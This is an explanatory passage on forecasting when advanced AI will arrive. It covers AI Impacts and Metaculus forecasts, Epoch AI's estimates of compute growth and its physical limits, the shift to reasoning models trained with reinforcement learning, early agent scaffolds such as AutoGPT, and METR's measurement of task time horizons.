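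The leading developers then stopped publishing the size of their models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. A rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters had circulated since 2021, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed it a few weeks before the release. Epoch AI has since estimated from indirect evidence that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 60 times as much as GPT-3's. OpenAI's report did say that the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The scaling trend still held, but outsiders now had to estimate each new model's position on it.

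A parameter count is still useful for estimating the memory and computation a model needs to run. The total determines the memory (about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each), and the active parameters determine the computation per token. The active count and the number of training tokens together give the training compute. By itself, a parameter count is a very weak guide to ability, and a forecaster who extended the growth in parameters from GPT-2 to Gopher would have counted Chinchilla as a step backwards.

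### The Metaculus forecast falls

Metaculus, the open forecasting platform, has been asking since 2020 when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send text, images and audio.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
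- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt.

The site also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot and always has an earlier forecast date. News stories often confuse the two questions.

Several impressive models appeared in the spring of 2022. Chinchilla came out at the end of March. In April Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes, and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Max Roser of the research publication Our World in Data noted that the Metaculus median moved about a decade closer that spring. It stood at 2040 at the end of 2022, so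 it must have been around 2050 before these releases.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The next median forecast is 2039, which Grace and colleagues take from a review that Epoch AI published in January 2023. If Epoch AI collected that figure after the release, ChatGPT had hardly moved the forecast in its first weeks, but the figure may be older. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the median fell much further, to the early 2030s. By January 2025 it was 2031.

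The fall makes some sense given the conditions. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, so the exam condition, which had looked distant when Gopher scored 60%, was nearly met. But GPT-4 could not build a model car, and forecasters who moved their dates by many years must have assumed that robotics would soon catch up or that a better language model would help with it. Many people also became interested in AI after ChatGPT, and the median could have fallen partly because these newcomers expected AGI sooner than the earlier forecasters did. A median from an open platform can't show how much of the fall came from newcomers and how much from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

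### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, hobbyists began to connect it to scaffolds that let it work without a person writing each prompt. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI, a script of little more than a hundred lines. The user gives it an objective, such as finding a venue in Lyon for a forty-person workshop, and the script then repeats this cycle:

1. It takes the first task from a list. At the start the list holds only one, which is to develop a task list.
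2. It searches its memory for earlier results that resemble the task, puts them into a prompt with the objective and the task, and sends the prompt to the model, which generates an answer.
3. It saves the answer in a database, along with a string of numbers representing its meaning, so that later searches can find text on similar subjects.
4. It sends the model the objective, the new result and the remaining tasks, and asks for any further tasks that are needed.
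5. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority, then goes back to the first step.

The original BabyAGI had no tools, so for the task "telephone the three best venues" it could only generate text about telephoning them. AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, added tools. Its prompt listed commands for searching the web, opening a page, saving a file and running a program. At each turn the model had to return its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command. The scaffold ran the command after the user approved it, added the result to the record and called the model again. Users could turn off the approval step and let it run unattended. Within about a month AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

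Most users found that it did not finish what they asked for. It would search for venues, read two pages, then run the same search again, or it would spend its time on a comparison of venue-booking websites that nobody had requested. There were several reasons for this:

- GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so earlier steps soon dropped out of the prompt. The memory search returned text on a similar subject, which was often not the text the agent needed, and without a record of having done a task the model would propose it again.
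- Neither program had an independent way to check whether a task was complete. BabyAGI asked for new tasks after every result and had no rule for stopping, so its list could grow faster than it shrank.
- If the model invented a fact, the script stored it in memory and later tasks relied on it.
- Developers had trained these models to give good answers to single messages. They had not trained them to carry out long sequences of actions and recover from mistakes.

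These mistakes accumulated. An agent that gets 90% of its turns right and never repairs an error finishes a twenty-turn task only 12% of the time. Failure was also expensive, because a call that filled GPT-4's prompt then cost between 25 and 30 cents, so fifty turns without progress could cost about $14.

In November 2023 Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, a test with questions that are simple for a person but require looking things up and combining several steps. People answered 92% correctly. AutoGPT running on GPT-4 answered about 14% of the easiest questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4 alone. On the middle level, where questions needed more steps, AutoGPT answered less than 1% and GPT-4 alone nearly 3%. AutoGPT improved performance on short tasks and worsened it on longer ones, which fits what users had reported. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes.

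No well-known forecaster seems to have published a new date because of AutoGPT or BabyAGI. That is reasonable, because the programs supported both sides. People who expected agents soon could point out that a hobbyist had built one in a few days and argue that better models would make it work, while doubters could point to the programs getting stuck in loops. To settle the disagreement, forecasters needed to know how quickly the length of the tasks agents could finish was growing, and in 2023 nobody had measured that.

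The closest thing to a record of expert opinion on such agents is a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It added seven new milestones, all of which required the AI to work with no further human input. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could build a website that takes payments, or download an open language model and improve it with further training. They put replicating a machine-learning paper about 12 years away and researching and writing a good one about 19 years away. Because these questions were new, there are no answers from before AutoGPT to compare them with.

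### Who answered the three surveys

AI Impacts ran almost the same survey in 2016 and 2022, so the answers to most other questions can be compared. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the 2016 survey, for which the team contacted researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023, it invited researchers who had published in six conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a small trial in which only one of two groups was offered payment. More people in that group replied, so the team offered everyone $50.

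| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | May–June | June–August | October |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person only some of the questions, chosen at random. In 2023, 1,714 usable answers came from people asked about HLMI and 774 from people asked about FAOL. Half of each group had to say how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. (The 40 was a slip in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the answers would stay comparable.)

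The team fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. Only two numbers control its shape, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points, and the team uses the curve that fits them most closely. The team then averages everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

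The headline figure is therefore not the median researcher's best guess. If three researchers' curves stood at 95%, 50% and 5% in 2047, the average would be 50%, even though two of the three were nearly certain, in opposite directions. In 2023, the team recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years, which lowers the average for every year only by that respondent's share.

### How far the dates moved

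The HLMI date moved one year in the six years after 2016, then thirteen years in the fourteen months after the 2022 survey. Sampling error can't account for the second shift. Grace and colleagues compared the averages for people who gave years for fixed probabilities, after trimming the most extreme answers, and found that HLMI had moved 12.5 years closer, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The same comparison gives 37.5 years for FAOL, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62, and about 22 years for the occupation of AI researcher.

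The shift was much smaller for concrete tasks. The survey asked about 32 of them in both years, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Their expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, though eleven moved later. One explanation for the difference is that most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move earlier. Another is that people answer a question about "every task" from a general impression of the field, and ChatGPT had changed that impression.

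Some forecasts, however, had moved later since 2016. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to master 15 of 18 tasks from the earlier survey later than the 2016 respondents had, and the year with a 10% chance of HLMI had moved from 2025 to 2027. The 2023 forecast therefore put less probability on the next few years and more on the 2030s and 2040s.

### How much progress depended on computing power

The survey also tested the assumption behind compute-based forecasts. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if there had been only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on larger training datasets, funding, or improvement in algorithms. They thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. They rated researchers' effort and algorithms as least important, but considered the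 effects of all five substantial.

In their preprint of January 2024, Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. They left that remark out of the version published in 2025. There are good reasons to treat the results with caution. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, which made the team suspect that they had misunderstood the question. Computing could also have come first simply because respondents had to imagine a larger cut in it than in the other inputs. The question halved the fall in the cost of computing on a logarithmic scale. If a unit of computing had become 100 times cheaper over the period, respondents had to imagine it becoming only 10 times cheaper, so each dollar would have bought a tenth as much. For funding, they had to imagine half as many dollars.

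The question was also about the price of computing, but most of the growth in the largest training runs came from buying more chips, which would fall partly under funding. The answers suggest that researchers did not think compute was the only driver of progress, but the answers can't be turned into a weight for a model like Cotra's.

### How the survey holds up

The most serious problem is the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which also appears in the raw answers and so was not created by the averaging. In Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it 2%. Grace and colleagues' preprint adds another possible explanation, that people picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The FAOL group had also just been asked to name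 a job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common kind of answer was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.

One piece of evidence supports the earlier date. The survey asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. At that pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But human-level performance in many separate areas of AI research is not the same as a machine that can do every task, and Grace and colleagues call the estimate very rough.

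People who cite the survey usually choose the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither. The team had already acknowledged this problem in 2022. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, reposted Grace's announcement of that year's HLMI date, in which she says that it "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

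The wording of each question also affects the answers. In 2023, researchers asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. In *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics, Grace (2025) lists this inconsistency first among the survey's real weaknesses and calls the numbers rough estimates. Averaging the two wordings can't show which is right, but using both in every round keeps the rounds comparable, since a wording that pushes dates later should do so in both years. Even the wording that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both wordings together in 2022.

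Most of the researchers invited, 85%, did not reply. Grace points out that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get a response rate of around 10%, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began it finished, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the sample.

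The team also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Most of Grace's defence, however, concerns the survey's well-known answers about human extinction. She shows that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, but she doesn't report the same check for the dates. Nobody can rule out that researchers who found the question silly chose not to reply.

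The survey's expansion from two conferences and journals to six does not explain the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the forecasts of people who had published at the original two differed from the others' by about three months for HLMI and six years for FAOL, far less than the 13 and 48 years by which the overall forecasts moved.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski also questioned the gamma curves that the team fits to people's answers, because some fit badly. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but he does not fully understand the small effect.

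His other changes had larger effects. He merged the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, and for each year he took the median probability instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. The difference between 2073 and the 2022 survey's date of 2060 doesn't show that researchers moved their forecasts later, because he applied the new method only to the 2023 answers.

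His findings about disagreement are more useful than the new date. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%. On FAOL, one large group of researchers put the probability for 2080 and 2100 near zero and another put it near certainty, so the average, which reaches 50% in 2116, describes neither group.

AI Impacts announced the reanalysis on its blog in December 2024, and Adamczewski reports that the organisation plans to use his code for later rounds. Grace and colleagues still used the gamma curves, the averages and two separate dates in the journal version they published in October 2025. Neither side's choices are clearly right, and a few defensible changes to the analysis move the median from 2047 to 2073, so it is not precise enough to plan around.

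### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

AI researchers expected HLMI substantially sooner in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. The questions, the two wordings and the method of averaging were nearly the same in both years, and differences between the samples can explain only a small part of the shift. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts changed than of when HLMI will arrive.

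The survey cannot show why the dates moved, because respondents were not asked what had changed their minds, and the comparison was between two groups at two times instead of the same people over time. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and AutoGPT were all released between those times. So were a public letter calling for a pause in training larger models and another, signed by many prominent researchers, that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Any of these could have changed the answers, and so could the opinions of colleagues who had read the same news.

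Researchers took the 2022 survey between June and August, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato, and their HLMI date was almost the same as in 2016. Metaculus forecasters had already moved their date about ten years earlier, because of that spring's models or at least at the same time as their release. The researchers could have read the same papers, and many worked in the same field, but most had not thought much about the date of HLMI. Products that they and everyone around them used daily may have made them think about it. In that case, some of the thirteen-year shift reflects evidence that was already available in 2022, and forecasters who had taken account of it then should not treat the researchers' shift as new evidence about AI. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, when most researchers had been using such models for two years.

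## 2024 to early 2025: whether computing power can keep growing, and models that reason at length

In those two years developers also kept making their training runs larger. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers releases up to May 2024, gives growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Epoch AI collected compute estimates for notable models, such as those that had set a benchmark record or gathered more than a thousand citations. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope depends on which models go in:

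| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest at the time of release | After 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0 times (3.1–7.3) |

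The figure of 9.5 is a poor guide to future growth, because language models started far behind the largest game-playing and image systems and grew unusually fast until they caught up around 2020. The size of the slowdown after 2018 is less certain, because Epoch AI left out two DeepMind Go programs that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them makes the slowdown look sharper and lowers the estimate of growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year.

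To check its estimates of how fast training compute grows, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and five times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. The growth rates came from data that included GPT-4, so this match overstates how well the method predicts. Someone with only the data from before GPT-3 would have found rates between about three and seven times a year, which implies between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2023. The largest model then, Google's Gemini Ultra, was inside that range at 5 × 10²⁵, but the range covers a factor of nearly twenty.

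The trend continued after 2024. In a later summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, and it implies fourfold growth each year. If training compute has kept growing by a factor of four to five each year, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use between 3 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, because the leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

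### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI attributed the growth in training computing power since 2018 to three causes. Each year, the largest training runs used 1.69 times as many chips, each chip was 1.41 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplying these gives growth of 3.6 times a year. The directly measured trend for the same models is 4.2 times a year. The two figures differ mainly because some models lack data on one of the three causes.

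In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. This is close to the growth in chip use, measured as the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, which was about 2.6 times a year. An hour on a leading chip cost about the same as before, but the chip did more computation in that time.

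Effective compute combines the growth in physical compute with the gains from better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. Multiplying the factors gives the total:

1.69 (chips) × 1.41 (speed) × 1.53 (duration) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 11 times a year

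At that rate, three years of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1,300. The last factor, algorithmic efficiency, is by far the least certain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of one halving every 5 to 14 months, which puts the total between 7 and 19 times a year. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by an order of magnitude. (Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean something else, the amount of research that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips.) Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones, so no single multiplier is right at every scale.

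Two of the factors are fairly close to their limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth in training compute to longer runs. It argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer who waits can start with faster chips and better methods and overtake a rival who started earlier. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, training compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2.

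The other limit is money. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's working life that the run used. If that cost grows 2.4 times a year, as it has been, a run would reach $1 billion around the end of 2026. Cotra had assumed a billion-dollar run slightly earlier, in 2025, but expected budgets to double only every two years after that. At the observed rate, a run would reach her limit of $400 billion in 2033 or 2034 instead of 2042. A forecaster who thinks compute drives progress should therefore give advanced AI a relatively high probability of arriving in the years before the mid-2030s and a lower one in each year afterwards.

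### Power, chips, data and latency

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by the end of the decade. The last column compares each central estimate with Grok 4.

| Limit | What sets it | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
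| Power | Electricity for data centres in several places | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 |
| Chips | Factory capacity for packaging and fast memory | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1,800 |
| Data | Text, images and video to train on | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4,000 |
| Latency | The minimum time that each training step takes | 3 × 10³¹ | 60,000 |

Power is the tightest constraint. Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as many operations. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. Power would therefore have to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts, the output of six large nuclear reactors. They thought a single site could get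 between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a developer would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

The data estimate depends on more than text. Another Epoch AI team estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the current trend continues, developers will reach that scale around 2028. Going beyond it requires images, video, model-generated text, or a kind of training that doesn't need new text.

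Latency matters because the layers of a model have to run in order, and thousands of chips must exchange results before the next training step can begin. A developer can put more text into each step, but beyond a certain point more text adds little. The number of useful steps in a run of fixed length is therefore limited.

None of these limits had stopped the trend by late 2026. Developers have changed where and how they build because of the power limit. xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and the largest sites that companies planned to open in 2026 had about a gigawatt each, well short of six gigawatts. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters of chips, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so splitting a run already works at that scale. Memory has been scarce, as Sevilla and colleagues expected. SK Hynix, the leading maker of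 the fast memory that AI chips use, announced in October 2025 that it had sold all its 2026 output. Latency was still a remote concern at Grok 4's size.

A shortage that raises prices can slow growth without stopping it. The estimates are for 2030, so they can't be properly tested yet. If compute grows fourfold each year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the power limit in late 2029.

### The dispute over larger pre-training runs

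A more immediate doubt was whether the extra compute was still improving models. Nearly all of it had gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In a talk that December he blamed the limited supply of data, saying that compute was growing but "we have but one internet". Sam Altman replied to the reports by writing "there is no wall".

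People in this debate often meant different things by diminishing returns. The scaling laws had always implied them, since each further reduction in loss takes about ten times the compute of the one before. The reports were news only if loss was falling more slowly than the laws predicted, or if the same fall in loss had become less useful. No developer published loss curves that would show a slowdown. OpenAI's release of Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 gave some evidence that the same fall in loss had become less useful. Its pre-training used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's.

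On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, it scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much smaller OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored 80% and 87% on the same two tests. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months. Pre-training still produced sizeable gains, but using the same chips for reasoning had become a better investment.

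Later evidence also counts against the view that progress from pre-training had stalled. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited much of the improvement to better pre-training. Vinyals had an obvious interest in saying so, but Todd also found in October 2026 that pre-training had kept improving models.

### How o1 and o3 used compute

OpenAI made the other use of the chips public in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1. Before answering, o1 generates a long chain of reasoning in which it tries approaches, checks them and goes back when one fails. Users had been asking models to reason step by step for years. OpenAI went further by training o1 to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely.

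OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025 with its model R1. For each problem the model generates a group of attempts, for example 16. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

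Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they must be verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check. Mathematics and code supply many such problems. The method mattered so much to people who thought data was running out because it does not need more human-written text.

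DeepSeek tried the method on a model that had seen no worked examples of long reasoning. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%. Its chains of reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length.

Longer chains of thought are a second way to use more compute, and they use it each time someone runs the model. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for either reinforcement learning or thinking time. o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

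OpenAI announced o3 three months after the o1 preview. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines, GPT-4o had scored about 5%. An early version of o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle. On FrontierMath, whose problems can take expert mathematicians hours or days, previous models had solved less than 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* gives o3's score as 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025, and forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. The version of o3 that OpenAI released publicly in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, probably because it had less thinking time and Epoch AI used a somewhat different set of problems. A forecaster who relied on the 24% would have overestimated the progress, but even 10% was several times the previous record.

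### Why training compute became a weaker guide

In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to scale. That was reasonable when developers used nearly all their compute in one way, but this has changed. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for its ordinary model, V3, and a further $294,000 to turn the underlying network into R1. This second step added little training compute, but the AIME score rose from 39% to 80%.

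Thinking time also makes a model's ability harder to predict from its training compute, because ability now depends partly on how long the model thinks. o3's two ARC-AGI scores differed by 12 points because it used more compute to answer the questions in one test than in the other. Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

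Timelines depended heavily on whether this was a single jump or a new trend. A good argument for a single jump was that compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast. OpenAI said that o3's training had used ten times as much compute as o1's, but a developer can repeat such increases quickly only while reinforcement learning takes a small share of total training compute. Once it takes as much as pre-training, its compute can grow no faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach that point within about a year. In July 2025, xAI reported using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training it.

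Improvements in method, however, could continue after the easy increases in compute had run out. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and by October 2026 he thought the compromise had been a mistake.

### What researchers thought about scaling and about dates

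Many researchers doubted that bigger models would be enough to produce AGI. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them from universities. In the survey, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

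The statement gives no date, although news reports treated it as a forecast that AGI was far away. It is also unclear which approaches count as current. A respondent who agreed could have meant that pre-training would fall short but reinforcement learning would supply the rest, or that neural networks in general would fall short. Many AAAI members come from older branches of AI, such as planning and logical reasoning, and are more likely than machine-learning researchers to think that neural networks lack something essential. The panel also collected its answers before o3's general release.

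AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, and released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests the large shift of 2023 was not just a reaction to the novelty of ChatGPT, which would have worn off by then. The announcement calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous one. Respondents could have used the o1 preview for three months at most before answering. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, as Todd notes, and AI did so in 2026. The survey is much more useful as a record of what researchers believed just before reasoning models spread than as a forecast for someone reading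 it in late 2026.

A researcher can doubt that scaling alone will produce advanced AI and still expect it fairly soon. Suppose she gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing HLMI by 2047. If scaling is not enough, she sees a 40% chance that someone will find the missing methods by then. Her total is 20% + (80% × 40%), or 52%. She would tick "unlikely" in the AAAI's survey and give AI Impacts a date close to its 2023 median.

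OpenAI's o1 is a small example of this. GPT-4.5's 37% on the AIME suggests that larger pre-training runs alone would not have produced a model that was good at competition mathematics, even with at least ten times the compute. OpenAI produced such a model in 2024 by adding another method. More compute makes additions like this more likely, since researchers can test more ideas, and AI systems may come to do some of the searching themselves. How much that would help is disputed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as far in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, while superforecasters gave 8%.

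Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. In early 2025 people mainly disagreed about whether skills learned on verifiable tasks would carry over to work that can't be checked automatically. Higher exam scores could not settle this, because every exam question has a checkable answer and takes a person hours at most, while many jobs consist of projects that last for weeks.

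## March 2025: measuring agents by the length of task they complete

In March 2025 METR published a measurement of how quickly AI agents were progressing to longer tasks, which forecasters had lacked when AutoGPT came out. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They then estimated the length of task, measured by how long people took, that each agent could complete with a 50% success rate.

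### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The original measurement used 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four files |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make the training script for a language model run faster without changing its behaviour |

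Most of the longer tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores every result. Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR based the human times on more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Most participants were outside professionals with about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Staff estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for about that long.

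Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the probability p of success depends on the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

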